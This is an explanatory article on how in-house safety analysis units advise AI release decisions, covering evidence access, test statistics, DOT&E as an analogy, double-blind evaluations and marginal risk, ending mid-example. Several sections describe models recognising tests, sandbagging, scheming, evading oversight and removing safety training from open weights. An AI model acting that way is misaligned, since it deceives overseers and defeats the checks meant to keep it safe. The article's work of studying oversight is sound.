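# In-house safety analysis for AI release and deployment decisions

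## What an in-house safety analysis unit does

An in-house safety analysis unit works out how each option open to its organisation would affect safety, and advises the person choosing among them. The analysts don't build the product or make the decision. The Pentagon, NASA and large banks have long had units that do some version of this work. At an AI developer, the product is a model, meaning a trained system such as the one behind a chatbot, and the decisions are about who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. A decision to widen access to a model is a release decision, even when the only new users are the company's own employees.

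### Builders, analysts and deciders

Builders train the model and design its safeguards. They know it best, but after months of work on it, they want to see people use it. Deciders, usually a chief executive or a few senior executives, are responsible for the whole outcome, including revenue and competition as well as safety. Analysts check the builders' evidence, work out what would follow from each available choice, and explain the trade-offs to the deciders.

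OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews one report on a new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then judges how much risk remains and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

A safety analysis unit evaluates the proposed release plan and also looks for alternatives that a reviewer asked only to approve or reject the plan would not consider. The company might release the model to fewer customers, wait a month for a better filter, or ship without the riskiest feature. Each of these options has different drawbacks and dangers.

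### Frameworks, cases, reports and residual risk

At many large developers, the analysts work from a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on such policies, and OpenAI (2026) now publishes a second document explaining how its practices correspond to the new legal requirements.

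A safety case concerns one system in one setting, whereas a safety framework covers every advanced model a company makes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, with evidence for each claim, that using a particular system in a particular way carries an acceptable level of risk. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of capability limits. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside experts who tested the model by attacking it, and forecasts of how later improvements will affect it. The scope covers use by anyone with a free account, and the argument leaves a buffer for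 a year of better prompting and tools. Once the model's capabilities exceed that buffer, the developer needs a new case.

The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. Besides showing that it followed its own framework, the developer has to explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, and therefore why the thresholds are set where they are. Analysts can contribute a lot to that explanation. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work there, and critics think they create false assurance.

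A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risks its models pose and of how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on these reports, with rules on timing, redaction and outside review. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the safety rules of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, requires a near equivalent. Developers who sign the code must send regulators a Model Report around the time a powerful model goes on the market. In it they justify why they find the risk acceptable, explain how they reached the decision, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Analysts can then watch for those conditions after launch.

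Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. Suppose a model without safeguards would help an unskilled attacker break into a company network, and a filter blocks nearly every such request. The residual risk comes from the requests the filter misses and from anyone who steals the model and runs it without the filter. Signatories of the EU code have to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. Decision-makers mostly choose among residual risks, which differ between options even when the safeguards are the same, because a filter protects less when more people can probe it.

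### One model from training to open weights

The earliest decision comes while the model is still training. The company can continue, continue with the model more tightly isolated from outside networks, or stop until it has better safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards before deployment for a "High" capability and during development for a "Critical" one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

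At this stage the unit would have to estimate what the model can already do, what it might learn before the next test, and what the developer would lose by pausing. The second is the hardest to estimate. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that particular capabilities can appear abruptly even while overall performance improves smoothly. Signatories of the EU code run lighter tests at preset trigger points, such as after a given amount of computing, and estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier.

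Then the company's own staff and software start to use the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that this internal deployment could carry more risk than earlier public releases did. The most advanced systems exist inside the developer first, where they may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and some may never be released. In particular, a model might covertly pursue goals its makers did not intend while researchers use it to build its successor. The argument is about future systems, and Stix and colleagues admit that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models in-house. A unit that the company consults only before public launches would have no say in internal deployment. The unit would need to advise on which employees and automated systems may use the model, for what work and with what permissions, and on who reads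 the logs. Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated team and an overseeing board for such questions.

A limited release gives the model to selected customers. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers, so it can watch how people use it and cut off their access. The release therefore produces evidence as well as risk. The EU code lists staged access among its examples of safeguards, in which the developer starts with vetted users and widens access as monitoring results come in. The unit would help choose the customers. Before launch, it would also have to write down which findings would justify widening access and which would justify withdrawing it, so that nobody treats a month without incidents as sufficient reason to expand.

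With general release, anyone can open an account, including people who want to defeat the safeguards and have all the time they need. Schuett describes how easily users "jailbreak" models (use prompts to get around their restrictions) and how some capabilities are discovered only long after launch. So the analysts have to judge how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attack, how much harm would still get through, and how quickly the company would notice. They also have to judge what the public would gain from general access compared with a longer limited release.

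Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets anyone download it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take them back, as Schuett points out, and users can remove much of the safety training with a little further training of their own. The residual risk is therefore close to the risk of the model with no safeguards, and the unit has to account for tools that nobody has invented yet. Schuett grants that open models also do society significant good. A company can hold the weights back at first and publish them later, but it cannot reverse publication, which is a strong reason to ask for more evidence here than at any earlier stage.

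### Neighbouring jobs

Several other groups work on the same models, and people inside companies sometimes hold two of these jobs at once.

| Who | The question they answer | Who acts on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | How can people make models safer, or understand why they misbehave? | Teams that train models |
| Evaluation team | What can this model do, and how does it behave in tests? | Builders and analysts |
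| Compliance staff | Does the plan meet the law and company policy? | Management |
| Internal audit | Do the company's risk controls work? | The board |
| Board committee | Does management handle the risk well enough? | The board and top executives |
| Outside evaluators | What do people from another organisation find? | The developer, regulators, the public |
| Safety analysis unit | What would each option lead to, and what would the company give up by taking it? | The person who decides |

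Evaluation and analysis are the two jobs easiest to confuse. Suppose the evaluation team finds that a model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. That finding doesn't settle what to do, because both defenders and criminals would want the model. The analysis unit works out whether giving only software maintainers access for a month would turn out better than a general release with a filter, or than no release. One reason to keep both jobs separate from the model's developers is that, as Schuett observes, developers often test their own models during training and have strong incentives to play down worrying results.

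Compliance staff can clear a plan that satisfies every rule even when a better plan is available. Schuett would like every leading AI developer to employ internal auditors, but they assess risk only indirectly. The chief risk officer tells the board how much risk there is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. An auditor could also examine whether the safety analysis unit saw the right evidence and whether its past estimates held up. Board committees can demand such answers but are unlikely to be able to produce them, since non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them.

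Outside evaluators have the most distance from the developer. Schuett (2022) writes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that they tend to lack context, access to sensitive projects, and continuity, because an outside audit usually captures one moment.

### The three lines, and where the unit fits badly

Many companies sort these roles using a scheme called the three lines of defence. Its origins are unclear, but bank supervisors were describing it, or something close to it, around 2000, and it spread widely after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it.

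People in the first line run the activity that creates the risk and manage that risk day to day. People in the second line provide them with expertise, monitor them and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. In Schuett's mapping, an AI developer's research leads and product managers form the first line, and its risk, legal and compliance staff form the second. The EU code divides responsibilities similarly, but calls them ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, with a board committee or similar body overseeing all three. Large signatories can meet the requirement for support and monitoring by assigning it to an executive who has no responsibility for research or product development.

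A safety analysis unit serves whoever makes the release or deployment decision, and may need to tell them that the builders' plan is the worst of four options. The unit formally belongs in the second line, but it differs from other second-line staff, who exist to help the first line (here, the builders) manage its risks.

The analysts' other duties also matter. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main body, revised the scheme in 2020, dropping "defense" from the name and describing roles instead of fixed lines. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model* keeps second-line staff within management, even when a chief risk officer reports directly to the board. When these staff assess, advise and report, their role is similar to an auditor's but less independent. When they set limits or write policy, the IIA regards them as taking part in the work itself. A safety analysis unit can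 easily do both. Analysts who drafted the thresholds in the safety framework are badly placed to tell the decider that the thresholds are too loose, and an engineer who designed a filter should not estimate what it misses.

In 2022, Schuett advised AI companies against giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because people there rarely saw risk management as their job. He also notes a common criticism of the scheme in other industries, that second-line staff lack the expertise to challenge the first line. At an AI developer, safety researchers and engineers have much of that expertise. A unit needs them to test the builders' claims properly, but if it hires mostly from this group, it will employ people who recently built the safeguards and may soon return to that work.

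The three lines scheme is most useful here as a list of conflicts to look for. The unit doesn't need to be reshaped to fit it, because Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the scheme reduces risk. The research he did find covers only internal audit, and some of it measures only the level of risk that managers perceive.

### The difficulty of being inside

In-house analysts are useful because they work inside the company. They can read the raw test results, question the engineer who ran the test, and hear about plans while they can still be changed. A company will also show its own employees things it would not show outsiders.

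Working inside the company also puts pressure on the analysts. They criticise the work of colleagues, and their salaries come from the company that would lose money from a delay. Critics of the three lines model, whose work Schuett summarises, found that second-line staff who work close to profit-seekers can adopt their appetite for risk, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A pause is extremely costly to a developer, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. This incentive can affect even people acting in good faith. An analyst who objected to the last two launches might soften the memo on the third to keep being invited to the meeting.

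Analysts who worked further from the builders would face less pressure, but they would also know less. The IIA holds that independence need not mean isolation, which is plausible for auditors because they answer to the board and can choose when to do their audits. But a unit that has to advise an executive on next week's launch needs the builders' cooperation immediately. The EU code lists "sufficient independence" for risk staff, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, among the signs of a healthy risk culture. It doesn't specify how much independence is sufficient, so each developer has to decide.

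## Access to evidence and the right to run tests

A summary is the easiest thing for builders to give an in-house analyst. It contains a table of test scores, a page on the safeguards, and a conclusion. The builders choose what goes into it, usually with a launch date in mind. An analyst who reads only summaries can check the builders' reasoning but not the facts it relies on.

### What a summary leaves out

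Analysts assessing a release need access to at least two versions of the finished model. One is the version customers will use, which has filters and has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The other has neither the filters nor that training, and testing it shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards. Analysts can't tell from the protected version's test scores alone whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or has the skill but refuses to use it.

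A summary can also describe a different version of the model from the one released, because developers may keep changing the model after testing begins. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest using cryptography to verify that the company deployed the same version it tested.

Training data and reward records show what the model learned from and which behaviour earned it a reward. Suppose a model's score on a deception test improves sharply between two checkpoints. The records might show that the builders had trained the model on questions very similar to those in the test, in which case the score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. An analyst who saw only a summary could mistake the higher score for progress. This overlap between training and test questions can happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals*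 (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Records of what the builders filtered out of the training data also let an analyst trace a worrying answer back to its source.

Raw evaluation transcripts record what the model did at each step of a test. A model could score zero on a hacking task because it lacked the skill, refused, ran out of time, or hit a bug in the test software. Only a lack of skill is reassuring, and analysts need the transcript to tell whether that was the cause.

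Summaries contain judgement calls too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the new model did 3.1 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated safety test of answers about images. Google staff read the flagged answers and concluded that the losses across their tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". They may well be right, but a reader with only the card can't tell where they drew the line. An analyst with the transcripts could reread a sample in an afternoon, and could also find runs that weren't reported. Trask and colleagues recount that one leading developer tried 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best.

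Usage and incident logs start to matter as soon as employees use the model. A summary typically counts confirmed incidents, but the logs also contain near misses, such as attacks that a filter stopped at the last step. Near misses show what people are attempting and how close they came. A low incident count may mean only that the company kept poor records. In a fictional audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, the company had deleted the relevant conversations on its normal schedule before investigators could examine them.

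Analysts also need to learn what staff know but never wrote down, such as which test they had to rerun, or which filter the engineer who built it doesn't trust. To do this, analysts have to choose whom to interview and talk to them without a manager in the room. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits, describes research that attributed shortcomings in audits partly to managers who screened the documents and interviews first. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of the actual work found that people systematically failed to follow written procedures.

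### Four kinds of information, and how to limit leaks

Gomez and colleagues sort all this information into four categories: structural, procedural, operational and technical. They took the categories from *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) and applied them to internal auditors. The categories suit release analysts equally well.

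| Kind | Examples | What nobody can judge without it | How to limit leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who decides, and what the company intends | Ordinary company systems |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether the safeguards are well designed | Confidentiality agreements, limits on handling documents |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether people follow the procedures | Interview rules, supervised review of messages |
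| Technical | Weights, test results, system logs | What the model does, and whether automated controls work | Secure rooms, limits on time and volume, monitoring |

Information further down the table is more useful for a release decision and would do more damage if leaked. A company has little reason to hide its organisation chart from its own analysts. But structural information alone can be falsely reassuring. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but failed to patch vulnerabilities it knew about. Procedural documents can support a narrow conclusion without access to the model, as when the testing organisation METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for evaluating an open-weight model. But the documents can't show what happened when OpenAI's staff applied those methods.

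Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to share sensitive material without giving everyone a copy:

- Under tiered access, general auditors can read policies and governance records, and only technical evaluators can reach weights or logs of simulated attacks.
- A clean room is a computing environment with no outside network connection, no clipboard and no screen capture, in which the company logs everything the evaluator does. For the most sensitive items, the evaluator has to come to a secure room at the developer's headquarters.
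- Time and volume limits let someone inspect material for a set period and only so much of it at once. OpenAI used such limits when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) explains that a developer can build a software interface that lets evaluators analyse a model's internal workings but not copy its weights.

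A company that fears leaks has good reason to put analysts in a clean room but little reason to refuse them access. In-house analysts already work behind the company's security, under the same contracts as the people who build the models. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. But that risk applies equally to the engineers who already have access. An analyst who can't take anything out of a clean room can't show the decision-maker a crucial transcript, so the company needs a quick way to approve excerpts.

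Sometimes the builders will still refuse access. Auditing standards distinguish "reasonable" assurance from "limited" assurance. Gomez and colleagues want auditors who lack technical access to offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. Release analysts can do the same by listing the evidence they asked for and didn't get.

### How little a clean test proves

Even with all the access it wants, the unit can miss rare failures in its own tests. If it tries 1,000 times to make the model help with a cyberattack and the model never does, the true failure rate could still be high enough to matter a great deal in a popular product.

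If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and it is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

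With 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. One failure in 1,000 runs raises it to about 0.47%. At a rate of 0.3%, a million such requests after launch would produce 3,000 harmful answers. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the unit needs 30,000 runs without a failure. Counting failures, however many runs the unit does, would not establish the target in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, a yearly probability of disaster below one in ten million. A safety case at that level has to rest mostly on an argument about what the model is unable to do.

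The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 runs are 50 prompts tried 20 times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the prompt, the unit effectively has closer to 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%. Attackers also search for a prompt that works and then share it, rather than picking prompts at random. So the bound applies to ordinary use that resembles the test, and gives the decider very little information about determined misuse.

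Analysts know how earlier models behaved and how the filter works, and they can see whether the model came close to failing. This evidence can justify an estimate well below 3/n. The extra confidence then comes from that evidence, so the analysts should examine it as carefully as they examine the test.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test rather than in real use. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company with a tidy file system or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. A model that notices them might behave better than it would in real use, or hide a skill by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If training rewards good behaviour on prompts that look like tests, even a model with no cunning may learn to behave well specifically on those prompts.

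This weakens the 3/n bound, and more runs can't fix it. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 100 of the 1,000 clean runs give evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the model recognises every test, the runs give no bound. The analysts usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they can't correct for it.

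Developers have started to measure models' ability to scheme, meaning to knowingly and deceptively pursue goals that conflict with the developer's. Google DeepMind's paper *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* treats two skills as prerequisites: working out and using facts about the setting in which the model runs, and getting around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails tests of both very likely can't scheme successfully once in use. According to its model card, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges testing the first skill and 1 of 4 testing the second.

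The argument is reasonable for models clearly weak at these tasks, but it gets less convincing with each challenge that a new model solves. It is also circular, because a model that recognised a test of situational awareness and deliberately failed it would get the same score as a model with no such awareness. Low scores are convincing only alongside other evidence that the model was trying.

Getting that evidence takes more than asking the model questions. In a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some to underperform in evaluations and others as decoys, and a second team tried to tell them apart. The institute used the contest to study ten detection methods. In general, analysts can train a copy of a model a little further on correct answers and see whether a missing skill returns suspiciously quickly. They can also look inside the model for signs that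 it has classified a prompt as a test. Both methods require the weights, or an interface that gives equivalent access. A simpler check is to compare test transcripts with logs of similar tasks in real use, which is another reason to want the logs.

### The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

The US armed services test weapons that they have spent years developing and want to succeed. Congress responded to this conflict of interest in September 1983 by creating the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, held by a civilian who reports directly to the secretary of defense. The first director, John Krings, took office nineteen months later.

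An operational test is a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical soldiers, sailors or pilots using the weapon. It comes after the engineering tests, in which developers check whether the parts work. The services still conduct operational tests through their own test agencies. The director's main power is to decide what counts as an adequate test. A major weapons programme can't begin operational testing until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. The director can also send observers. The law bars the manufacturer's employees from running the test, except in roles they would perform in war.

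The statute gives the director unusually broad access to records. It covers all records and data in the department that the director considers necessary for the job, so a programme manager can't withhold a file by calling it irrelevant.

After the test, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department can't decide to move a major programme to full production until the secretary and the congressional defence committees have this report, but the secretary can still buy a weapon that did badly in the test. The director also sends Congress an annual report.

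These reports have had mixed effects on individual weapons programs. In 1985 Krings reported that the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, did not adequately protect the troops it was supposed to cover. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion on it. Later directors reported repeatedly that the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship, was not expected to keep fighting after a significant hit. The Navy kept buying it, but in 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel halted new contracts beyond 32 ships, partly because of doubts about its survivability.

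The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford shows what raw counts can add. In its annual report for 2020, three years after the Navy accepted the ship, the office calculated that the new catapults had averaged 181 launches between serious failures across 3,975 launches. The requirement was 4,166 launches between failures.

The office insisted on testing the F-35 fighter in simulated missions against modern air defences that no test range could reproduce. Building the simulator took years, and the department didn't approve full production until March 2024. By then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under what was still legally early, limited production. An AI developer could make the same mistake by calling a release limited while adding customers every week.

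In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and reduced its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found the office was doing redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The argument has some merit, because each service has its own test agency, a second layer of review takes time, and troops waiting for a new weapon have to fight with the old one.

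Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that so small a staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The strongest argument against the cut is that the services' test agencies belong to organisations that want the weapons, so their work can't fully replace the director's. One failed programme can also cost more than several years of running the office. The savings are easier to count than the harm from weaker testing, which may take a decade to appear.

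Hegseth's order did not change the statute, so the director kept the right to see every record and the duty to approve every major test plan, but had about half as many people to review them. Acting directors ran the office until Amy Henninger took over in March 2026. A unit at an AI developer could lose its usefulness in the same way while keeping all its formal access.

### Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations

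Google has separated testers from builders by company practice. Its guide for developers, *Evaluate model and system for safety*, describes four kinds of safety evaluation. The model's builders run development evaluations throughout training to check it against its launch criteria. A group outside the model development team conducts assurance evaluations "for governance and review", usually at the end of a training run or other milestone. These cover Google's safety policies and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, persuasion and cyberattacks. The other two kinds are red teaming, in which specialists attack the system, and evaluations by outside experts.

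The group strictly controls its test sets and passes only high-level insights back to the people training the model, to prevent the leakage described earlier. If builders see the questions, they can train the model on them, deliberately or not, and the next score will partly measure memorization. The drawback is that builders learn less about what to fix. If they hear only that the model is weak on requests about pathogens, they have to work out which requests, and may fix the wrong thing. This is worth accepting for a release decision, because builders have their development evaluations for finding faults, and whoever makes the decision needs at least one score that nobody has trained towards.

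Google last updated that guide in November 2024, and its later public documents say less about the practice. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind spokesperson who said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through assurance evaluations before release. Google had not yet published a model card, so outsiders knew the tests had happened but didn't know their results. The Gemini 3 Pro model card, from November 2025, lists development evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews, but not assurance evaluations.

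That doesn't show that Google stopped doing them, because the card presents its list as incomplete. In the human red teaming it describes, specialists outside the model team still do the work and the model team still receives high-level findings, which were the two main features of the older practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach. These two cards are evidence of what Google disclosed up to early 2026, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card was updated in October.

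Held-back test sets are harder to arrange with an outside evaluator. The developer could read any questions the evaluator sends to its servers, but it risks losing its most valuable asset if it sends the weights to the evaluator instead. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial of a method meant to avoid both problems.

The trial used a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its own memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one side rents the enclave from a cloud provider. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running on it, and both sides check that this matches the software they agreed to. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each side reviews the other's code, with secret parts blacked out,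 and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. It then sends the results to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The questions covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes the software that coordinated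 the exchange. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public test data.

The pilot was a real advance on that, but its protection was incomplete. Google's engineers found it too difficult to remove proprietary code from the system running the model, so AVERI could not inspect all of it but accepted the arrangement. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services also verified the signed fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. Their technical report explains the method but gives no scores, so it shows that the procedure can work but not how safe the model is.

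Keeping the questions secret stops the builders from training towards the test, but it doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise that a question is part of a test even if it has never seen that question. A unit has to deal with both problems.

### The access a unit at an AI developer would need

The most valuable Pentagon rule to copy is that the director decides which records are necessary. A unit at an AI developer would need standing access to checkpoints with and without safeguards, training and reward records, transcripts and logs, so it doesn't have to ask a busy engineer for each file. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors should also get internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. The case for giving these to in-house analysts is at least as strong, since they need to know what the company assumed last time and whether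 that proved true. Access has to begin during training, before the company's staff start using the model.

The unit would also need a say in the important tests before they start. It is much easier to agree beforehand on which version the testers will use, how many independent trials they will run, and what result would change the plan than to argue afterward about whether a result counts as a failure. The evaluation team can still do most of the testing, as the armed services do. But the unit should keep its own test set that the builders never see, and be able to run it without their permission. To look for hidden skills, the unit would need the right to train a copy of the model further, in a clean room if necessary.

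The unit needs people, computing power and time to do this work. Running a test 30,000 times takes 30,000 hours of model time if the model works alone for an hour in each run. A unit can't do that for every danger, so it should use its budget for tests whose results could change which option looks best. It also needs enough days before the launch to read the results, which OpenAI's testers lacked with GPT-4o in 2024. If there is time for only 1,000 runs and none finds a problem, the analysts should give the decision-maker the 0.3% upper bound on the failure rate, along with their best guess at how many of the tests the model recognised as tests.

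## Comparing the options for a release

Test results describe a model but don't determine whether to release it. A thousand test runs without a failure imply a failure rate of at most about 0.3%. That could justify an immediate launch, a month's delay or no launch, depending on how much harm a failure would do and what would be lost by waiting. Options analysis, which the Pentagon made routine in the 1960s, uses such evidence to rank the choices.

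### The steps

1. Frame the decision. Write down who decides, by what date, and what they are choosing. "Is the model safe?" is too vague to analyse. "Should every paying customer get the model on 1 March?" is a decision.
2. List real alternatives. The company must be able to carry out each one, and at least one should be slower than the builders' plan. A list with one sensible plan and two absurd ones is a recommendation in disguise.
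3. Choose the baseline, meaning the situation against which to measure harm.
4. Estimate what each option would lead to, including harm, lost benefits and the cost of delay, over the same period and in the same unit where possible.
5. State the uncertainty as a range for each estimate, with the evidence behind it.
6. Find which assumption would change the ranking if it were wrong.
7. Ask what more testing is worth, given its cost and the chance that the result would change the choice.

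It matters that analysts list the alternatives and choose the baseline before they start estimating. Those who estimate first tend to estimate only the builders' plan. If they choose the baseline after seeing the numbers, somebody will suggest the one that makes the launch look best.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk an option adds to what would exist without it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to measure their absolute probability well, but that comparing two situations can be meaningful even when both probabilities are uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards heightened marginal risk as one reason to cover a danger in a safety framework. A model that only matches existing tools would not meet this criterion.

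Williams and colleagues list four possible baselines: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. For internal deployment, the natural baseline is often the process the model would replace. Suppose a model will review code changes that engineers review now. The number of dangerous changes that either reviewer misses may be impossible or too expensive to determine. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing the difference between the old and new processes in such cases, without first establishing how good either is.

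The dispute is mostly about using competitors' models as a baseline. If a rival has already published a model that helps criminals break into company networks, a stricter filter on a similar model would annoy honest users while the criminals used the rival's model. Anthropic makes a related argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. For open weights, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement that a release should be compared with existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies.

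Despite agreement on the principle, there are few measurements. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models.

Williams and colleagues think the competitor baseline often gives the wrong answer. Lowering safeguards to a rival's level leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal may use the most famous model even if a lesser-known one has weaker filters. The argument also fails for accidents, because bad medical advice does more damage as more people receive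 it, whatever rivals do. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, having both roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

The company also has to know what the rival's model can do and how well that model's safeguards work. It may struggle to judge these things even for its own model. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

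Even if every marginal risk assessment is correct, the total risk can become unacceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that this can happen when each new model looks only slightly worse than what is already available. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with invented numbers that make it about thirty times smaller. In this example, each of three developers is 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, and 10% likely to have made it safe enough by then. The probability of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. Each of the three can claim this same marginal risk, but their claims add up to less than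 9 percentage points of the 89% total.

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI lets itself adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition slows a race to the bottom, but the minimum protection OpenAI requires of itself still falls when the rival's protection does. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. For one biological and chemical weapons threshold, its July 2026 policy suggests comparing with a world that has only the best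 models of 2023.

A release memo should give both comparisons. The no-release baseline measures how much harm the company's model would contribute to, and the competitor baseline measures how much of that harm the company could prevent by holding back. A company can be responsible for harm that it couldn't have prevented alone. Williams and colleagues point out that some courts would hold each of several asbestos mines liable for a worker's illness, even though the other mines would have caused it anyway.

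### An invented example

This example uses an invented company and invented numbers. The company has a model that is good at finding weaknesses in business software, and the serious flaw would be a way around the model's filter that criminals could discover and share. Costs are in millions of dollars, measured against the best case of releasing a flawless model today.

The analysts put the probability of a serious flaw, p, at 0.10. A flawed model would do 2,000 units of harm after full release, so the expected harm from releasing now is 2,000p, or 200 units. Each day of delay causes a loss of 1 unit.

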